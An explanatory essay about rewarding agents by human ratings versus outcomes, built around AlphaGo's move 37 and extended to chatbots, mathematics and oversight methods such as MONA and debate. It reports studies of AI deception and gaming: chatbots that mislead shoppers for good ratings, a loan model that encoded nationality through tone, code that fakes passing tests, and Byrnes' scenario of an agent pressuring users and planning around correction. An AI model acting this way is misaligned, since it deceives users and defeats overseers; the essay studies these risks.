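Over many games, the average of *z* is the move's true chance of winning. Suppose a shoulder hit wins 54% of games but the rater expected 46%, while a solid move wins 50%, as he expected. The shoulder hit then gets the higher average score only if *w* is above one half. A rater who gives the result a third of the weight in his score would still teach the agent to avoid the better move.

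Praise for lucky wins is less of a problem than it sounds. If the rater praises every move in a won game by the same amount, the luck averages out over many games, as it does with win reward. The harm comes when he treats some kinds of move differently from others. In this invented example, he gives a bold sacrifice full credit when it wins and partly forgives it when it loses, while a solid move gets little credit for a win:

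| | Chance of winning | Score after a win | Score after a loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid move | 52% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| Bold sacrifice | 40% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.58 |

An agent trained on these scores would choose the sacrifice and lose more games.

A thoughtful rater can also give more useful feedback than the result alone. A program rewarded for winning treats every move in a lost game as slightly worse, whereas a professional may see that a blunder at move 150 lost the game and not mark down move 37. The program could then need thousands fewer games to learn. But the professional has to use his own judgement to decide which moves mattered, so his old opinions can affect the ratings again. Someone who blamed Lee's mistakes for AlphaGo's victory could still have thought that AlphaGo won in spite of move 37.

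### An experiment with simulated outcomes

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated real outcomes, because waiting for them is often slow or risky. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution, for example, and only the chatbot can see which of three models has it. If the customer rates the conversation before buying, the chatbot can earn a good rating by making a product sound suitable when it isn't. During training on these ratings, satisfaction rose while the customers' real benefit fell.

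For the other version, a language model simulated the purchase and its outcome before the rating. The chatbot could not improve this simulated outcome by exaggerating, because the product's features did not depend on what it had told the customer. A language model also played the customers during training, but 200 people tested the finished chatbots:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
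|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, measured by returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid. Before they learned the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same, although one was much worse for them.

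A shopping outcome takes one step to simulate, and anyone can check whether a television has 8K resolution. To simulate the outcome of move 37, someone has to play both sides for about 170 more moves, and the result depends on who plays them. If professionals play, the rater learns how the move works out for professionals. A program trained to win could play instead and show how the move works out for that program, but the ratings would then depend indirectly on the win reward.

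### Why some researchers want ratings without outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues deliberately keep outcomes away from the rater in MONA, their safety method. They rank six ways of producing a rating, roughly from safest to least safe. In the first, the rater judges whether the action would help if he had to finish the task himself. In the second, he predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, and Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases. In the third, a stronger forecaster, such as a research team or a prediction market, makes the prediction. The last three use outcomes: the rater finishes the task in a simulation, the agent finishes it in a simulation, or everyone waits for the real result. An immediate score for move 37 belongs near the safe end of this ranking, and a score given after an hour at the spare board with the program belongs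 towards the less safe end.

In one of their experiments, a language model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model did what they feared and learned to describe applicants of some nationalities in a more doubtful tone, then base its decision on the tone. It did not do this with MONA, but the hidden signal came back when the researchers replaced the forecast of a step's usefulness with the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task.

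Ratings based on outcomes therefore reward any method that produces a good outcome, including methods the rater would reject if he understood them. This is an advantage in Go, where the rules define winning completely, and Farquhar and colleagues say move 37 was good for that reason. Where the reward has gaps, a strategy that nobody understands may be a discovery or may exploit a gap, and the overseer may not be able to tell which. Farquhar and colleagues would rather lose some brilliant strategies than risk a system learning harmful ones. They didn't recommend this trade for the systems of 2025, which they thought could do only limited harm.

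They also reply to Liang and colleagues that hindsight ratings deal with flattery, where a single misleading answer earns the reward, but encourage schemes that take several steps. They expect it to be safer to keep outcomes out of the ratings and deal with flattery in other ways. The two sets of results are compatible, since the shopping chatbot misled people within one conversation and the loan model needed two coordinated steps. For a Go program, neither danger is a reason to hide the game's result from the rater.

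### Letting a rival program attack the move

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) uses Go to explain how a weak judge could assess a strong player. If AlphaZero shows a move, only someone about as strong can say whether it is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer with its best countermove, the first copy can reply, and so on until the game ends and even a novice can count the points.

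In logical notation, where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every", a move *b₁* wins for Black if

∀w₁ ∃b₂ ∀w₂ … Black has more points at the end

In words, Black has an answer to whatever White replies, another to whatever White plays next, and so on. A rater who scores *b₁* immediately has to judge this whole tree of replies unaided. In a debate, the rival looks for the most damaging *w₁*, the program looks for the best *b₂*, and the judge considers a single line of play instead of the whole tree. Irving and colleagues prove that if both sides argue perfectly, a judge who can make only quick checks can settle far harder questions than he could by checking one proposed answer. These include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

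Real programs make mistakes, so one line is weaker evidence than the theorem suggests. The result also depends on where the line stops. If the debate runs to the end of the game, the judge only counts points. A full-length debate therefore amounts to rewarding wins, and Irving and colleagues describe AlphaZero as a debate with the rules of Go in place of the human judge. If the debate stops after twenty moves, the judge has to decide how much Black's influence in the centre is worth, and a professional who undervalues influence will still undervalue it. Short debates would correct the ratings of sacrifices that pay off quickly, but might not correct the rating of move 37.

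The rival is still useful, because a program that chooses its own main lines can leave out the awkward ones. A professional at the spare board can supply the opponent's replies himself, but only those he can think of, and a copy of the program would find better ones. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compares debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer. It reports that weak judges did slightly better with the single adviser than with debate when the adviser was right, but much worse when it was wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in experiments with human judges, many of the errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

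The gap in strength still matters even with a rival, though. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight tasks in which debate did best, but every method succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger.

### Can a weak player pick out the honest adviser?

Two informal chess games tested this directly. *Deception Chess* describes the first, in which a player called Alex, rated very roughly 800 to 900, faced a computer program that the organiser estimated at 1200 to 1300. Three advisers rated up to about 1600 discussed each move with him. One was honest, and the other two were secretly trying to make him lose.

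Alex won, but afterwards he thought there was a 70% chance that one of the liars was the honest adviser. That liar had mostly given good advice to gain his trust. At move 21 the honest adviser recommended an aggressive queen move. The liar thought it was the best move available, but made up a danger that the queen might get trapped. Later engine analysis showed that the danger was real, so the lie helped Alex.

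Near the end, the honest adviser proposed a pawn sacrifice that he thought would lead to a simple win. Everyone else found it suspicious, and Alex played a different move. The adviser wondered afterwards whether he should have kept quiet about moves that looked suspicious, even when he thought they were right. An agent trained on approval would learn to keep quiet about such moves.

Alex also said that judging the suggestions was much easier than finding moves himself, and that he recognised good moves he would not have considered. In the second game, a newcomer to chess had advisers rated about 1900. Short of time, he captured a rook as one of the liars suggested, although the honest adviser insisted that it was a terrible blunder. He lost, but later named both liars correctly. Two games are far too few to estimate how often people would choose well, and the organiser never arranged a third.

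### Can experts learn to value such moves?

The designers could try to improve an expert's judgement instead of helping him with each rating. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; first version 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters. They searched the network's internal activity for patterns that corresponded to chess concepts, then made puzzles from positions where those patterns appeared. According to the chess blog post *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, the grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

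Each grandmaster worked through 36 to 48 puzzles in three phases, first solving puzzles unaided, then studying AlphaZero's own lines, and finally solving new puzzles on the same concepts. The four players' scores rose from 0 to 42%, 33 to 58%, 25 to 42% and 38 to 44%. These percentages fit 12 puzzles per phase for three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make 13 correct answers out of 52 before the lesson and 24 out of 52 after it. That gain is a little more than twice a typical chance fluctuation. All four players studied AlphaZero's lines, so there was no comparison group to show how much they would have gained from practice alone.

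To answer correctly, the players had to find the move that AlphaZero preferred. A rater only has to recognise a good move, which is probably easier. So a short lesson might change a professional's ratings more than these scores suggest, at least for the ideas it covered.

Go professionals have been learning from programs since 2016. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used KataGo to assess 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, measuring how far each move lowered the player's win rate compared with KataGo's choice. Quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points, and moves that took a game into a sequence nobody had played before improved by 1.1. Those new moves had been 0.6 points worse than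 the others before AlphaGo, but were only 0.1 points worse afterwards.

The data covered only the first 60 moves of each game. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player argues that players can copy engines from memory in this part of the game, and that related data show no improvement after move 60. Shin and colleagues had tried to rule out copying. They found that moves different from KataGo's first choice had also improved, as had moves from 21 to 50, by which time 99% of games had reached a new sequence. The critic replies that Go players memorise sequences for one corner at a time. One of his games became new at move 7, yet he had memorised every move either player made up to move 36 in its local setting. Engines also rate many early moves almost equally, and players know several of them, so a move can differ from the engine's first choice and still come from memory.

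The critic seems to be right that these tests can't separate understanding from memory. His figures also help show how small the gain was. On his computer, one extra point of compensation for White changes the win rate at the start of a game by 16 percentage points, so an improvement of 0.6 percentage points on each of a player's first 30 moves would be worth about one point on the board.

Memorised knowledge is more useful to a rater than to a player. A professional who has only memorised that an early 3-3 invasion is playable will stop marking it down, so the agent can learn it. But memorising wouldn't prepare him for the next strange move. The designers would also have to be careful about keeping old ratings when retraining. This helped in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues, but here it would preserve the prejudice that the raters had just lost.

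Professionals' improvement seems to have depended on how they studied. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) assessed 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found no meaningful improvement while players could see only the moves AlphaGo had chosen. Their play improved after October 2017, when free programs began to show win rates and replies for any move a player wanted to try. Players had also had more time to adapt by then, so the win rates and replies may not explain all of the improvement. A commenter in *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* suggests finishing a game unaided before comparing one's moves with an engine's. Raters could similarly score a move before looking at the engine's evaluation.

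### Could they have learned without a program trained to win?

In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues studied a simple task that rewarded a kind of sacrifice. People made ten moves through a network of nodes, and the best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points. In all-human groups, one of 600 participants discovered it. In 15 other groups, the first of five generations included three programs that had learned from the points they scored. People in later generations learned the strategy from the programs, and in nine of these groups it survived to the last generation.

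The programs had practised on 1,000 networks and the first generation of people on only six, so part of the programs' advantage was experience. People chose whom to copy by average score, and 90% of those who could choose a program did so. In the researchers' computer simulation, the programs' discoveries no longer took hold when learners picked their teachers at random. If the participants had chosen teachers by how sensible their moves looked, few might have copied a strategy that begins with losses.

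Go professionals also learn from winning and losing, but they play too few games to detect small differences between moves. Shin and colleagues' database has just over 100,000 professional games from 71 years. Distinguishing a move that wins 52% of the time from one that wins 50% takes about 5,000 games with each, so a move would have to appear in about one game in 20 for the whole database to show the difference. Professionals avoided moves like the early 3-3 invasion because of the rule against them, so they never collected the results that might have overturned the rule.

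Raters can also learn from sources other than a program trained on wins. Ken Thompson's endgame tables corrected the chess manuals, and the raters' own games could in principle have vindicated a player like Takemiya. But both sources rely on who wins under the rules, and neither could have assessed thousands of Go openings by 2016. As raters learn, their judgement limits an agent less. But they could learn little about quiet moves like move 37 from an agent trained only on their approval. It could show them tactics they had missed, but it would value influence in the centre as they do. They would find out that they were wrong only by playing the games to the end and seeing who won.

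## What does the Go case show about language models trained on human ratings?

Karpathy, Silver and Sutton used board games to make a point about chatbots. A chatbot's language model first learns to predict the next word in vast amounts of human writing, and its makers then train it on people's ratings of its answers. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, explains that raters might have rated AlphaGo's strangest moves poorly, so a model trained on ratings may never learn to produce the equivalent in science or business. This is why Silver wants AI to learn from scratch.

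Kahn also writes that all the experts commentating on move 37 were sure it was a mistake, which goes well beyond the recorded reactions. Kahn's inference about chatbots doesn't depend on that claim, but it has the same gap as the argument about Go, because a chatbot that never offers an idea its raters dislike could still answer far more questions correctly than the raters can.

### What chatbots share with the Go program

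People who rate chatbots usually judge answers before they know how following them would turn out. Someone who compares two pieces of tax advice for five minutes won't find out which would have saved more money. The shopping chatbots that Liang and colleagues trained pleased customers at first but served them badly.

Raters also share biases. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while the researchers Barry Marshall and Robin Warren suspected a bacterium. A model trained on the approval of a thousand doctors then would have learned to play down the bacterium, which turned out to cause most ulcers. Adding more doctors wouldn't have corrected this, just as a larger panel of Go professionals wouldn't have rated the early 3-3 invasion any higher.

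Gao and colleagues measured how language models exploit a reward model's mistakes, so we don't need an analogy with Go for that problem.

### What is different about chatbots

A Go program that learned only from ratings would get all its knowledge of good play from its raters. A language model, by contrast, has already learned from more writing on medicine, law and chemistry than any rater has read. Ratings mostly change how often it gives answers it could already give, so the rater only needs to tell better answers from worse ones.

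Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of questions correctly. A rater sees two independent answers to each question and picks one. If one answer is right and the other wrong, he picks the right one with probability *a*. The chance that the chosen answer is right is then

0.36 + 0.48 · a

because both answers are right 36% of the time and exactly one is right 48% of the time. A rater who guesses leaves the model at 60%. One with *a* = 0.8 raises it to 74%, even if he could not have answered a single question himself. But if the wrong answers sound more convincing and *a* is 0.3, the figure falls to 50%, and training on his choices would make the model worse. The model's extra knowledge is therefore an advantage only where raters can recognise it.

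How well human raters recognise a good answer depends on the task. A programmer can run code to see whether it works, but advice on a company's ten-year strategy is probably as hard to judge as a shoulder hit in Go.

For many tasks, approval is part of the goal. Unlike a Go move, which can win even if professionals dislike it, a wedding speech fails if the guests dislike it. Ratings are a more natural reward here, provided that the raters' taste resembles the guests'. Even mathematicians want more from a proof than correctness. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses a large batch of proofs by an AI model. He expects that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas once they understood them, and he wants to keep human understanding at the centre of the subject. Rewarding a model only for correct proofs would not train it to write proofs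 that people can follow.

### Rewards from checkable results

When Karpathy wrote his essay in August 2024, reinforcement learning for chatbots usually relied on human ratings. He thought it could achieve much more with an objective reward. Developers have since made such rewards a standard part of training, especially for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*, these models depend heavily on reinforcement learning, which works best where answers are clearly right or wrong.

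Mathematics suits this method because a program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method. It learned briefly from human proofs, then generated more than 100 million further proof steps by itself, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. In 2024 it reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

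Two years later, AI was solving problems that professional mathematicians could not. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions and 27% settled special cases. For 42% of the problems, OpenAI included a complete proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it succeeded on roughly 9%, using about three hours of ordinary computing per result. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

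So language models are no longer limited to the level of human mathematicians, at least in finding proofs. We can't tell from this how much the reward contributed, because the models also became larger and used more computing, and nobody has published a comparison with an equally large model trained only on mathematicians' ratings. Tesauro's 1992 backgammon experiment is still a cleaner test of the reward's contribution.

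The results count against the claim that AI must discard human knowledge to surpass it. AlphaGo Master started from human games, and language models start from human writing. In both cases, later training let them surpass the people they had learned from.

### Would mathematicians have approved in advance?

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid of 10,000 points with unit spacing has 19,800 such pairs, or nearly 2*n*. Erdős found that grids with a carefully chosen spacing have slightly more, and conjectured that no arrangement has many more. In its usual form, the conjecture states that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 OpenAI published a counterexample. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians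 have mixed feelings* reports that many mathematicians considered it AI's most significant result up to then.

Suppose OpenAI had asked experts in April to choose between a plan to prove Erdős's conjecture and a plan to look for a better arrangement of points. Those who believed the conjecture would probably have preferred the first, and an agent trained on their choices would have spent less time on the search that succeeded. However, mathematicians routinely look for counterexamples to conjectures they believe, so their preference might have been weak. They would also have changed their minds once they had checked the finished construction, so a rating given then would have rewarded the discovery. Unlike experts judging a Go move, they would not have had to wait for a hundred more moves to see its value.

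OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is as hard as solving the problems exactly. Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction, so she and her colleagues probably would not have proposed the approach. It is less clear whether they would have rejected it. Unlike move 37, a completely new construction may not break any familiar rule, and an expert shown a rough sketch might have found it interesting.

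The rest of the October release is harder to judge. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts and a short summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. For the others, we can't see which strange-looking ideas the model had to pursue before it succeeded. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, so most were not lucky finds of a single counterexample. djbinder likewise found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Results that weren't counterexamples needed longer arguments, with more intermediate steps that a rater could have marked down.

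### The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks

If raters hold models back, we would expect models to improve fastest where a machine can check the result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe such a pattern, a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced.

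This is weak evidence for the ceiling claim, though. An agent limited to its raters' level should write papers about as good as theirs, and one trained for approval should be especially good at pleasing reviewers. These papers fell short of that level, so something else must have limited the agents first.

Several things may make trial and error harder to use in research than in Go. A research project takes many steps, and one early error can spoil the rest. Developers can generate millions of mathematics problems for practice, but not millions of research projects with known outcomes. Trials in the real world are also slow and sometimes dangerous. At a panel discussion with Silver in September 2025, the physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad said that an AI could in principle learn by trial and error to steer the proton beam at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, but that one mistake could melt the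 beam pipe. Her fellow panellist Kyle Cranmer said that reinforcement learning works well when experiments are fast and almost free, as they are in Go (Harris, 2025, *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science*). Silver agreed that it belongs in areas where an agent can learn from small mistakes.

The reviewers' verdict is a form of expert approval, so it could in principle undervalue an unusual but good paper. But the reviewers were unambiguous, so it is hard to believe that they repeatedly misjudged good work the way experts first misjudged move 37.

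### Choosing a reward outside games

Replacing raters with measured results creates a problem outside Go, because most measurable results only roughly match what people want. AlphaGo didn't have this problem because winning at Go was exactly what DeepMind wanted.

Karpathy has become more doubtful about reinforcement learning for this reason. The Decoder reports that he calls its reward functions "super sus", meaning unreliable and easy to game, and considers them poorly suited to teaching intellectual problem solving. He still thinks reinforcement learning is better than imitation and expects its use to grow, but he believes people learn more efficiently, in ways nobody has yet reproduced in machines. The theorems of 2026 make his doubts about problem solving look too strong, at least in mathematics. His worry about gaming is more persuasive for tasks without a reliable checker. A program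 that checks proofs is hard to fool, but a model rewarded for code that passes tests may be able to replace the tests with a line that always reports success.

In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raises this objection to Silver and Sutton's own proposal. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could compute the reward from signals that suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", these might be heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would then adjust how the network combines the signals. Byrnes replies that a sufficiently capable agent could score better by forcing the user to exercise, or by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward doesn't help, because the agent could also pressure the user into reporting satisfaction.

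In a 2025 podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver answers that the system would notice people's distress and change course before it did much harm, though he doesn't claim to have a full solution. He and Byrnes disagree largely about whether such corrections would keep working. Byrnes accepts that developers can fix a badly chosen reward today by switching the agent off and trying again, but he expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. His examples concern agents far more capable than those of 2025, so the evidence from Go can't settle the disagreement. Byrnes also agrees with Silver and Sutton that learning from experience will produce the most powerful systems, and admits that he has no safe reward to propose either.

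From this point of view, a limit set by human approval can be worthwhile. Byrnes points out that Silver and Sutton welcome effective strategies that people don't understand, while their DeepMind colleagues designed MONA to prevent them. He thinks MONA gives up too much ability, but giving up some makes sense where a measured result could hide serious harm. A hospital might reasonably reject a treatment plan that no doctor can follow, even if the plan scores well on every recorded measure. A computer-checked proof or a Go move needs little such caution.

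### Silver's and Sutton's new companies

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. He wants to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", according to a person familiar with his thinking (cited in Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In April the company raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation, which Kahn calls Europe's largest seed investment ever. Sovereign AI (2026), a fund backed by the British government, was among the investors. The company still had no product in June, when it chose Google to supply its computing (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). By September it had hired four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues.

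His plan goes much further than replacing ratings with results. Two of his investors, Huang and Lin, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will use no human data and will learn only from its own actions, "in a world built to teach it". That would extend the step from AlphaGo to AlphaZero beyond games.

Sutton has also co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. He and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator (Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*). An agent trained in a simulator would therefore have to keep correcting what it had learned once it reached the real world. AlphaZero didn't have to, because it practised and competed under the same rules.
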